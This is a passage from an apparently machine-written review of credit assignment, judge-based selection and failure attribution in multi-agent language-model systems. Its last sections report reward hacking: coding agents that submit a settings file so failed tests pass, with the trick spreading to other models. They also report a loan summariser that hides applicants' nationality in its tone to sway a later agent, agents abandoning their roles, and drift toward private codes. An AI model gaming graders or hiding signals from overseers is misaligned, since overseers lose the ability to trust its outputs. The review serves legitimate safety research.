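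Tracing was the most accurate of the low-compute methods, but the test favoured it because the agents worked independently, so removing one couldn't change what another wrote. In a chain, removing an agent might lead later agents to find a different route to the answer, or to fail without a message they expected. Tracing can't detect either effect from one recorded run.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested four workflows with more complex roles, using 50 cases each. They inserted false information into one agent's output at a time and measured how far the final score fell. The agents' ranking by traced credit had an average correlation of 0.87 with their ranking by damage when the false information was moderate or severe, and 0.61 when it was mild. Some agents that contributed little content could still ruin the result. For example, an agent that only approves or rejects the others'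 work may add no information to the answer but can still block it. Traced credit is therefore a poor guide to which agents most need protection from errors or attack.

### Learning a local score from final results

Every method so far has to analyse each new run, and most re-run part of the system. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses continuations to train a model that can score new outputs without running the later agents. A system's components may be language models, search tools or settings such as the number of documents to retrieve. Each component has a local reward function that takes the component's input and output and returns a number. The functions share one language model, Llama 3 8B, with a small separate output layer for each component.

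A higher local score should mean a better expected final result. Wu and colleagues state this as a condition on any two outputs $y^+$ and $y^-$ that component $k$ might produce from the same input $x_k$:

$$r_k(x_k,y^+) \geq r_k(x_k,y^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^+] \geq \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^-]$$

Here $r_k$ is the local score, and the expectations average over what the later components might do. The condition doesn't include local correctness. In the delivery firm's chain with the careful checker, the planner's local score should be higher for plan B than for plan A, even though plan B's total is false, because plan B leads to a right answer 80% of the time and plan A only 46%.

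To train the score, the system runs up to component $k$ and generates two outputs from the same input. It runs the later components from each and labels the output with the better average result $y^+$. Training then minimises the ranking loss

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_k,y^+) - r_k(x_k,y^-)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for that pair is 0.31 if plan B scores one point above plan A, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if plan A scores one point higher.

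The labels can be wrong, because a worse output sometimes leads to a better result by luck. Wu and colleagues used one full run for each output in a pair, in a system that recommends products. With one run from each of the firm's plans, the results would differ 52% of the time, and plan B would win 82% of those cases. Training on many pairs can still produce a score that ranks the outputs correctly.

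### Updating the components and their scores

Optimas improves one randomly chosen component at a time:

1. It looks for a change that raises the component's local score. For a prompt, it generates a few candidates and picks the one whose outputs score highest on average. For a model with trainable weights, it uses reinforcement learning with the local score as the reward.
2. It runs the system on 20 validation tasks with and without the change, and keeps the change only if the final results improve.
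3. If it keeps the change, it collects a small batch of new pairs and updates the local scores, using some old pairs as well.

The last step is necessary because changing one component can make the other components' scores out of date. If the firm switched to the cheap checker, plan A would become the better plan, but the planner's local score would still rank plan B higher until training on new pairs corrected it. Changing the planner would also give the solver unfamiliar inputs, on which the solver's local score might be unreliable.

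The validation step guards against errors in the local scores, but 20 tasks are a weak test. If each task is scored right or wrong and the results vary independently between runs, a change with no real effect could pass up to 44% of the time.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the process ends at a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. A better configuration may still exist, but reaching it would require changing more than one component at once. For example, a planner might do best to write its plan as a table, but only if the solver's prompt also explains how to read the table.

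### Results on five systems

The table shows each system's final score before and after optimisation, along with the best result from the other methods. It also shows how often the local score, or a judge, gave the higher mark to the output with the better expected final result, which guessing would do half the time. The judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with 20 examples in its prompt.

| Task | Original system | Best other method | Optimas | Local score agrees | Judge agrees |
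|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 84.9% | 51.3% |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 65.3% | 49.5% |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 76.6% | 54.4% |
| Questions that need several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| Programming | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 90.6% | 42.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but they calculated two of the gains in that average against a weaker one. For product recommendation they used the original system, although another method did better, and for programming they used the best other method, although the original system did better. Using the stronger baseline in both cases lowers the average to 10.6%.

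The evidence is strongest for the two search-based tasks, where Optimas gained about 10 and 17 points over the original systems. The gain in product recommendation was 3 of 99 users, and the gain in programming was fewer than 2 of 70 tasks. The medical test had 500 questions, but Optimas beat the best other method by only 1.2 points on it.

The local scores agreed with the final results 78% of the time on average, while the judge was right only 49.5% of the time. This is evidence against relying on a judge to predict downstream effect from the text alone, though a newer model might do better. MASPO makes the judge's task easier by running the chain and showing the judge the later outputs. The 78% agreement also suggests that a trained model can learn to predict downstream effect better than the small critic Chen and colleagues tested, although the tasks and measures differ.

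When Wu and colleagues trained several local scores for the same component, the ones that agreed better with final results usually led to larger improvements. But across the five systems, the two whose local scores agreed most often with final results, programming and product recommendation, improved least. Knowing which of two outputs is better doesn't help much if the component can't produce a good one.

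A local score learned from the final measure also reflects that measure's quirks. In the question-answering system, the final score penalised extra words, so the local score favoured short outputs, and the optimised prompt limited their length. This raised the final score, but a user who wanted explanations might have preferred the original prompt.

Optimas used about as many system runs as the two main prompt-optimisation methods it was compared with, averaging 710 per system against their 790 and 800. These totals exclude the computing time for training the local scores and any trainable components. The detailed count for the product recommendation system also seems to include training pairs for only one of that system's three components, so the true count may be higher.

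### Additive splits and scores for each action

Chen and colleagues mention two other methods that avoid re-running the system for every agent. COSAC fits an additive split, in which the agents' contributions sum to the team's result, without grading any further outputs. A strictly additive split can't represent redundancy, because it gives reader A the same contribution whether or not reader B is present. MAPPA rewards each action throughout a run using feedback from an AI judge, but the reward reflects the action's downstream effect only as far as the judge can predict it.

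The table compares these methods with C3 and MASPO.

| Method | What it re-runs | What it compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | The Solver, without the Thinker's message | Results with and without the Thinker | Did the Thinker's presence help? |
| Exact Shapley value | Every possible group of agents | Results before and after an agent joins each group | What is each agent's share of the result? |
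| SHARP | The rest of the run, with one worker's output hidden | Results with and without that worker | Did this worker change the result? |
| Semantic cooperative games | Nothing | Groups of agents whose messages support each part of the answer | Whose information does the answer rest on? |
| Optimas | Later components, to label training pairs; the whole system, to test changes | Two outputs from the same input | Which output is likely to lead to a better result? |
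| COSAC | Nothing that needs new grading | Contributions that sum to the team's result | How much did each agent add? |
| MAPPA | Nothing | A judge's scores for individual actions | Does this action look useful? |
| C3 | All later agents, several times for each message | Messages written from the same context | Was this message better than the agent's usual one? |
| MASPO | The chain, with a new prompt for one agent | Local, next-agent and final outputs under the old and new prompts | Does the new prompt help this agent and those after it? |

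## Does selecting intermediate outputs with a judge raise final accuracy?

A judge can also choose among an agent's candidate messages while a chain is running. This is harder than choosing between prompts, because a bad choice affects the answer immediately instead of being averaged out over several questions.

*MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the selection of intermediate outputs on six multi-agent systems. When a judge made the selections, accuracy rose by about four points on average, but the change ranged from a 9-point loss to a 12-point gain.

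### Three candidates at every step

All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini. In Debate, two agents answer a question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. DyLAN runs four agents for up to four rounds. AFlow and ADAS search for one layout to use on every question, MaAS picks a layout for each question, and MAS-Zero designs a new one each time.

Each system wrote three candidates at every step and continued from the best one. A step was either one agent's message or a full round, depending on the version. In AFlow, a round is the entire workflow, so the round-level version chooses among three finished answers.

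Three kinds of verifier made the choices:

- **Judge.** GPT-5-mini explains its reasoning and ranks the candidates.
- **Reward model.** Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, gives each candidate a score.
- **Process reward model.** Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with 7 billion parameters, scores steps. Its training data came from single models solving mathematics problems.

The judge's instructions list correctness, quality of reasoning, completeness and logical consistency. They don't mention later agents, so the experiment mainly tests selection by local correctness.

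The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, and from GAIA, where most questions require a web search. The table shows how many points the judge added to each system's accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| System | AIME 2024, each agent | AIME 2024, each round | AIME 2025, each agent | AIME 2025, each round | GAIA, each agent | GAIA, each round |
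|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | +7.0 | −1.5 | +1.1 | −8.5 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| AFlow | +10.7 | +3.8 | −1.4 | +0.7 | +10.2 | +7.1 |
| ADAS | +10.8 | +8.3 | +4.2 | +6.9 | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| MaAS | +4.2 | +0.8 | +2.8 | +9.7 | +5.9 | +10.2 |
| DyLAN | +4.5 | +3.3 | +4.5 | +5.6 | −1.3 | −3.9 |
| MAS-Zero | +10.0 | +12.2 | +6.7 | −7.8 | +6.9 | +7.5 |
| Average | +7.9 | +4.5 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +3.8 | +4.4 |

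Debate's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 74.13% to 81.11% with a judge after each agent, but was 72.67% with a judge after each round. Venkataramani and colleagues write that Debate benefits more consistently from checks after each round, but when a judge does the checking, this is true only on GAIA.

The choice of verifier mattered more than when it was used. The next table averages over all six systems and both versions.

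| Verifier | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA | Settings in which accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | +6.2 | +2.0 | +4.1 | 29 of 36 |
| Reward model | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.9 | 22 of 36 |
| Process reward model | +0.6 | −3.7 | −1.3 | 16 of 36 |

Selecting intermediate outputs with the process reward model after each agent caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 35.56% to 20.00% for MAS-Zero on AIME 2025.

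### How many questions are a few points?

Each AIME exam has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. AFlow, ADAS and MaAS used some of the questions to find their layouts, which left 24 for testing, worth 4.2 points each. Debate's gain of 7 points on AIME 2024 therefore amounts to about two questions, and MAS-Zero's loss of 15.6 points to fewer than five. GAIA has 103 questions, so each is worth about one point.

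Accuracy also varied between runs on the same questions. For Debate on AIME 2024, the standard deviation over three runs was 3.4 points without selection and 1.9 with a judge after each agent. With that much variation, a gain of 7 points would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But the study makes 108 such comparisons, so about five would show a result this unlikely even if selection had no effect. MAS-Zero's loss is stronger evidence, since it would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The widest spread between runs was 15 points, for ADAS with a judge after each round on AIME 2024, where the reported gain was 8.3.

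Adding a judge after each agent raised accuracy for all six systems on AIME 2024, and in 15 of 18 settings across the three benchmarks. This overall pattern is more reliable than any single result, but the settings share questions, so the 18 results are not independent.

### Why the judge did better than the reward models

The judge gave the highest accuracy of the three verifiers in 24 of 36 settings, twice the 12 expected if all three were equally good. Venkataramani and colleagues suggest that a general language model better handles the varied messages in a multi-agent run, which are unlike the reward models' training data.

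Another reason could be that GPT-5-mini is a stronger model than the two small reward models. A further test partly addresses this by also using the much weaker GPT-4o-mini as a judge. With selection after each agent, average accuracy over all the systems and benchmarks was 47.0% with no verifier, 48.8% with the reward model, 49.9% with GPT-4o-mini, and 51.8% with GPT-5-mini. FARE-20B, a model trained specifically to evaluate answers, reached 52.6%. So even GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than the reward model, and it was only 1.9 points behind GPT-5-mini.

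Average accuracy was highest, at 53.8%, when the judge read only the candidates for the current step. It was 51.8% when the judge also read the full history of the run and 52.0% when it read a summary of that history instead. On GAIA, the summary was worse than the full history for five of the six systems, perhaps because it left out details the judge needed to check a search result. The good results without any history are consistent with the judge mostly assessing each message on its own.

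In one example, the judge appears to have solved the problem itself, which was the agents' job. The problem was to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The judge worked out the answer, 109/128, and compared the candidates with its own solution. It chose an incomplete candidate with correct formulas over one that multiplied two counts as if they were independent.

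### Selection can only choose from what the agents wrote

The result of selection can never be better than the best candidate. In the delivery firm's chain with the careful checker, suppose the planner writes three plans, each equally likely to be plan A or plan B. All three are the same a quarter of the time, and then the choice makes no difference. The method of choosing matters in the remaining cases:

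| How the firm chooses among three plans | Chance of a right final answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.63 |
| By whether the plan's statements are true | 0.50 |
| By the plan's effect on the final answer | 0.76 |

A judge that scores local correctness picks plan A whenever it is available, so selection lowers this chain's final accuracy. Even a perfect judge of downstream effect can't raise it above 0.80, the chance of success with plan B.

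A judge can't help if none of the candidates can lead to a right answer. One GAIA question asked about a flag shown in a library's online search engine, and the first agent couldn't open the site. One candidate for the next step explained at length how to look up the flag, then asked for a screenshot. Even a clearer explanation would not have identified the flag's country.

This also explains which questions benefit most. If one candidate leads to a right answer with probability $p$, three independent candidates and a perfect judge raise accuracy to $1-(1-p)^3$, the same formula as for repeated attempts by one model:

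| Chance with one candidate | Chance with three and a perfect judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | over 0.99 | 0.05 |

The experiments broadly agree that selection raises final accuracy. Venkataramani and colleagues found that it mostly turned questions a system sometimes got right into ones it got right in all three runs, and rarely did so for questions the system had failed every time. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because the clearest results come from the best of many configurations, which the researchers picked after seeing the scores.

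Selection also does not fix a poor team design. GPT-5-mini working alone averaged 58.3% on AIME 2024, while MAS-Zero scored 37.8% without selection and 50.0% in the better of its versions with a judge. The researchers had limited MAS-Zero to one attempt at designing a team and removed its standard building blocks. With five attempts and a judge after each round, it reached 58.3%, the same as the single model. In that setting, the process reward model also no longer hurt results on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.3%.

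### Can a judge find the step that decided a failure?

A judge that selects messages has to recognise a harmful one before its effects appear. Finding the harmful step after a run has failed should be easier, since the judge can read everything that followed.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark to test this. It targets the decisive mistake defined earlier, the first one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This counterfactual definition assumes that the later steps follow correctly from the correction, which may not happen with real agents. If the firm's planner gets the distance wrong and the solver separately uses the wrong fuel price, correcting the distance and re-running the solver still gives a wrong answer. The planner's mistake is decisive only if we assume that the solver would then use the right price.

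In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three experts identified the decisive steps by reading 184 failed runs, without re-running anything. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o, the main judge in those 2025 experiments, identified the labelled agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole record at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Its best result for the exact step was 14.2%, when it read one step at a time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the exact step was close to zero.

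*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a judge can blame the right agent for the wrong reason. GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of the benchmark's hand-crafted cases but the right step in only 6.90%.

### Better results in 2026

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model first map which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses the decisive error.

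In one failed run, the task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. An agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, which matched the human label.

The table compares DeFA with a judge that reads the whole record at once. Both used the model GLM-5.2.

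| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Judge | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text subset | Judge | 67.4% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text subset | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

On the original benchmark, DeFA picked the exact step more often than the judge did, but the judge came within three steps of the label almost as often as DeFA.

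Both methods score higher on Who&When Pro, probably because each failed run in it has a single known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed, so each run was sound up to the inserted error. Natural failures can contain several mistakes, which makes their causes harder to identify.

High accuracy can also come from labels that tend to fall at certain positions in a run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data. Many agents in their own set of runs had given up too early, and the labelling rule marks the point of giving up as the decisive step. Replay confirmed that an action had made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures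 (11%), and on those the last-step rule was close to chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that uses only a step's position.

Some researchers doubt that every failure can be traced to a single step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, depending on one's perspective. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) looks for sets of events that must be repaired together, like the firm's wrong distance and wrong price.

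### Testing the blame by correcting the step

A more direct test is to correct the step blamed for a failure and see whether the run then succeeds. *DoVer* (2025) does this to debug multi-agent systems, turning each suspected error into an edit and re-running from that point. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the same idea to grade judges. Its runs come from single agents handling refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop, so the results may not carry over to multi-agent chains.

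Each of 13 models read 62 failed runs and, for each run, named one step and a replacement action. The system restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. It did the same with the agent's original action as a control. The score is the success rate with the replacement $a'$ minus the rate with the original action $a$, which estimates $Q(h,a') - Q(h,a)$. The control is important because replaying the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time.

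Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and the smallest gain was 32.3 points. No difference between any two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered the smallest one's gain by 15 points. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any of the 13 models.

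A single label can mislead. In one run, for example, an agent had dealt with a claim for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43.

| Replacement | Successes out of 5 | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| A better email at step 43 (nine models) | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Looking up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 | 0 |
| A different refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 | 3 |

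Two different steps could be repaired, but a change one step before the email made things worse. Scoring against a label of step 43 would count step 34 as wrong, and allowing a tolerance of one step would count step 42 as correct.

Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the same step as most other models. GPT-6 Astra ranked first for agreement but eighth for repairing runs. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.43, so a model's agreement with others about the cause only weakly predicts how well it repairs runs.

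Hindsight helped at least one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Its gain on the same runs fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points when it had to intervene as the runs unfolded, without knowing that they would fail. Three other models showed no clear difference. The researchers did not test choosing among candidate messages, but a judge making that choice also doesn't know how the run will end.

### Deciding which steps to check

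Checking every step is expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Sherlock* that a single check can cost up to 53.2 times as much as producing the original output, and that more expensive checks are not always more accurate. Their system therefore runs counterfactual tests in advance to decide which steps to check.

Each test damages one step by changing the agent's instructions, removing some of what it reads or replacing its output, then reruns the rest of the workflow. A step's vulnerability is the average drop in final accuracy, with each kind of damage weighted by how often it occurs in real systems. Across 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, the last step was the most vulnerable, followed by the first. Middle steps were less vulnerable because later agents could often correct the error, though middle steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than the other middle steps.

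Sherlock checks the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs, until it reaches the budget. For each step it also chooses a type of check, using a small model trained to maximise

$$U = P - \lambda C$$

where $P$ is the gain in accuracy from the check, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy has to improve to justify the expense. Later agents start work while the check is still running. If the check changes the output substantially, the system discards their work and runs them again.

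Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than with no checks, and the checks cost 26.0% less than in workflows designed by AFlow's search. Total time fell by up to 48.7% when later agents started early. But the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and one type of check used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B to criticise the output. Part of the gain may therefore come from consulting a better model, which would help less in a system that already uses the best one available.

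Sherlock prioritizes checks by vulnerability, which measures only the damage an error would do. The value of a check is roughly the chance of an error, times the damage it would do, times the chance that the check repairs it. A step that almost never goes wrong may therefore not be worth checking, however much depends on it.

### Would the same tokens do more in a single model?

Selecting from three candidates at every step at least triples the number of messages. MAS-Zero averages 21.6 steps per question, so it writes about 65 messages and calls the judge about 22 times. Venkataramani and colleagues didn't compare selection with giving one model the same number of tokens.

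In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) made that kind of comparison for multi-agent systems in general. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). In one design, several agents answer independently and a judge picks the best answer. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions that each take several facts to answer.

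| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential chain | Debate | Several answers, judge picks one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, splitting the tokens between several answers and selecting one scored 8.5 points lower than letting one agent think for longer. The gap had nearly closed at 10,000 tokens because the single agent had stopped improving. Selection makes more sense once a model no longer benefits from thinking longer. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with selection than alone at the two highest budgets.

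Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ everything the agents could read, and $M$ the messages they write from it, then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any that was not in the context. This assumes that a single agent can make good use of the whole context. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential chain beat the single agent. The chain also won with only 100 thinking tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

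The limit only caps token use, and the single agents used far fewer tokens than the multi-agent systems, so the comparison if anything favoured the multi-agent systems. But it covers only text questions answered without tools, and models that are now old. It also tests a judge that picks between finished answers, as AFlow's did after each round. Selecting intermediate messages could do better, because it can stop an error before later agents build on it. Testing that would require giving a single model as many tokens as MAS-ProVe used for extra candidates and judging, for example to solve each question several times and take a majority vote.

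## What can go wrong when agents are rewarded for their effect on later agents?

A judge that picks a bad message spoils one run, but a bad reward during training changes how an agent writes in every later run. If an agent's reward depends on what follows its message, training favours any wording that earns the reward. Often that will be a true and clear message, but a message can also earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, swaying a later agent, or doing that agent's job for it. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't want.

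### Exploiting a flaw in the final grader

Suppose the delivery firm's grading program accepts any answer that contains the number 144. One trip costs 28.80 euros, so a planner can have the solver list the cost of one trip, two trips and so on up to ten. The fifth entry is 144, so the program always accepts the list. Re-running the chain from this plan, as C3 does, would give the plan a $Q$ close to 1, higher than plan B's 0.80. Yet the list doesn't tell the firm what it spent, and running more continuations wouldn't correct the score.

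In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight coding models with a flawed grader of this kind. The models first learned facts about testing software from synthetic documents, then were rewarded for passing a test program that also loaded files they had submitted. All four learned to pass without solving the task, for example by submitting a settings file that turned failed tests into passes.

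Each of these models trained alone. Hu and colleagues then used two of them as teammates for models without this training. After reading ten programs that one of the two had written for other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 used a trick in 84.9% of its own programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could revise the program using the test results, it used a trick in 24.9% of cases.

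The trick can spread along a chain even if no one trains the later agents. Suppose each coder reads $k$ passing programs from the coder before it, and a small share $x$ of those programs use the trick. The coder sees one such program with probability of about $kx$ and then copies the trick with probability $\theta$. If it solves a share $u$ of tasks honestly, the trick's share among its own passing programs is about

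$$x' \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the trick grows by a quarter at each step if coders solve 40% of tasks honestly. If they solve 80%, it shrinks by more than a third, because better coders dilute it with honest programs. Selecting messages only by whether they pass the final grader can therefore spread a hack without further training.

### Persuading a later agent

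Now suppose the firm has no reference answers and rewards the planner whenever the checker approves the result. The planner could claim in plan B that the accounts department has confirmed the total of 1,020 kilometres. If the checker then stops redoing the arithmetic, the planner earns its reward for a wrong answer.

The same sentence would backfire if the firm compared answers with 144, because plan B succeeds far less often with a careless checker. Misleading a later agent raises an agent's reward mainly when the later agent decides the reward, or when the reward itself is wrong.

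*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a case with a deliberately wrong reward. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The same model performed both steps, but the second step had no access to the original application, as in many chains. The rewarded decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A judge penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

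The model learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it included a warning that the expenses left very little disposable income. Each summary made the rewarded decision more likely without giving the real reason for it.

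Persuasive messages appeared in Hu and colleagues' chains even though the agents weren't trained to write them. On hard tasks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro coders copied one another, comments justifying one of the tricks became more common and more convincing. Coders were probably more willing to copy a trick that came with a convincing excuse.

### Abandoning the role

A planner can also work out the cost itself and write "the answer is 144 euros" in its plan. The message is true and readable, and the solver only has to copy it. Final accuracy rises, but the planner and solver no longer divide the work in a way that is useful to the firm.

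*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) reports this in a chain trained only on its final answers. A 7-billion-parameter decomposer read a question and supporting passages, and was meant to split the question into sub-questions for a 0.5-billion-parameter solver. During training, the share of sub-questions that contained the final answer rose from 14% to 60%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 55%.

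To find out how much of that gain depended on planted answers, Cao and colleagues added a penalty called Role Anchor. It compares the model's predictions for the next token $v$ under its role prompt and under a neutral prompt:

$$u(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{role prompt}) - \log p(v \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

This difference measures how the role prompt changes the model's behaviour. The penalty grows as the pattern of differences across likely tokens moves away from what it was before training, so the model can still improve in ways that don't alter its role. With the penalty, only 14% of sub-questions contained the answer, and accuracy reached only 30%. The penalty removed 86% of the gain, averaged over three training runs.

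That percentage may overstate the role of planted answers, because the penalty could also block useful learning. Cao and colleagues compared penalties of different strengths, and accuracy under the strongest was 35%.

In their other chain, a reader had to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. The researchers swapped the passage for one that implied the opposite answer. A reader trained only on final answers followed the new passage 59% of the time, compared with 87% for one trained with the penalty. It had learned to answer from memory, which helped in training because the search component sometimes retrieved the wrong passage. Without the swap, its accuracy was 44.7%, compared with 38.0% for the reader trained with the penalty.

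Whether it is a fault for one agent to do the whole task depends on why the developer divided the work. A firm that only wants the right answer could keep the planner and drop the solver. But a reader that ignores its passages will give outdated answers once the documents change, and a decomposer that includes the answers in its output leaves no separate steps to check or hand to cheaper models.

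The separation between roles can also fail without training. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested models that write the prompts for other agents and reports that they often copy information meant for one role into another's prompt. GPT-5.5 had an overall leakage rate of 49.1%. If a coder receives the private tests this way, it can write code for those tests instead of solving the problem.

All three mechanisms have therefore occurred in trained models, but under limited conditions. Only Cao and colleagues showed any of them in separate agents trained together, and their models were small. Farquhar and colleagues also trained two agents to bid against each other in auctions, expecting them to learn to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried sharing their price limits but settled on ordinary bidding, and the researchers consider the test inconclusive. The claim that strong models trained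 as a team would learn to mislead one another still rests on argument rather than experiment.

### Do messages stay readable?

A reward for the final answer doesn't require readable messages. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that, for single models, such a reward allows the written reasoning to drift arbitrarily far from human language, whereas training on fixed examples does not. They also prove that any limit on this drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

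The second result is weaker than it sounds because of how they define drift. They measure how far the model's distribution over reasoning and answers is from a human one:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\pi$ is the model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Being right more often than people also counts as drift. If people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of at least 1.2, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of at least 3.0, even if both models reason in perfect English. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better answers require unreadable reasoning.

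In their experiments, when the base model could not already do the task, training on final answers changed its language more than training on examples did. Runs that started from the same model and data also drifted in different ways. If the same happened in a chain, a planner's messages might be clear only to the solver it had trained with.

The loan experiment shows signs of such a private code. Early in ordinary training, the summaries swayed an untrained copy of the model almost as well as they swayed the model in training. Later, the trained model read the hidden signal better and the untrained copy read it worse. Keeping the later agent fixed would prevent the two agents from developing a code that only they share, but it would not guarantee that people can read the messages. Sullivan and Koller cite work in which language models could still use compressed text that people could not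 read.

### The case for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued in 2022 that developers should avoid these incentives by supervising how a system works instead of what it achieves. They wrote for Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit. In a process-based system, people divide a task into steps they understand and train each step on demonstrations or feedback for that step alone. In an outcome-based system, they optimise all the steps together for the final result.

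Their practical argument is that many important tasks have no outcome to train on, because no one can wait thirty years to grade a forecast or a policy. But people trust some plans before seeing results. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and how it would unfold.

They argue on safety grounds that a capable system will eventually find ways to score well without doing the task well, if that is easier. Understanding what each part does could prevent this, but optimising the whole system for one measure "messes with the meaning of the components", so people can no longer interpret the parts separately. Cao and colleagues' decomposer, from four years later, is a small example of this.

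Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that the history of machine learning favours training systems as a whole, since systems trained this way replaced hand-structured ones in vision and language. They hoped that people running process-based systems would reject changes that make the roles of the parts less clear. One reader objected that these people would have little reason to do so when they could get better results by optimising everything together.

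### MONA: approval without reward from later steps

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned part of this argument into a training method. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step $t$ gets credit for its own reward and for all later ones. In MONA, it gets credit only for

$$r_t + r_t^{A}$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^{A}$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The training is short-sighted, but the forecast is not. An agent can still learn to make long-term plans if the overseer sees why each step helps. It has no incentive to set up a later reward in a way the overseer doesn't expect.

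The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two with language models, both methods used the same scores for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests, then code that the tests grade | Repeats one trivial test ten times and writes code that passes it | Varied tests; lower measured reward, but better code on separate tests |
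| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Exceeds 0.4 by passing on nationality | About 0.4, the most possible without nationality |
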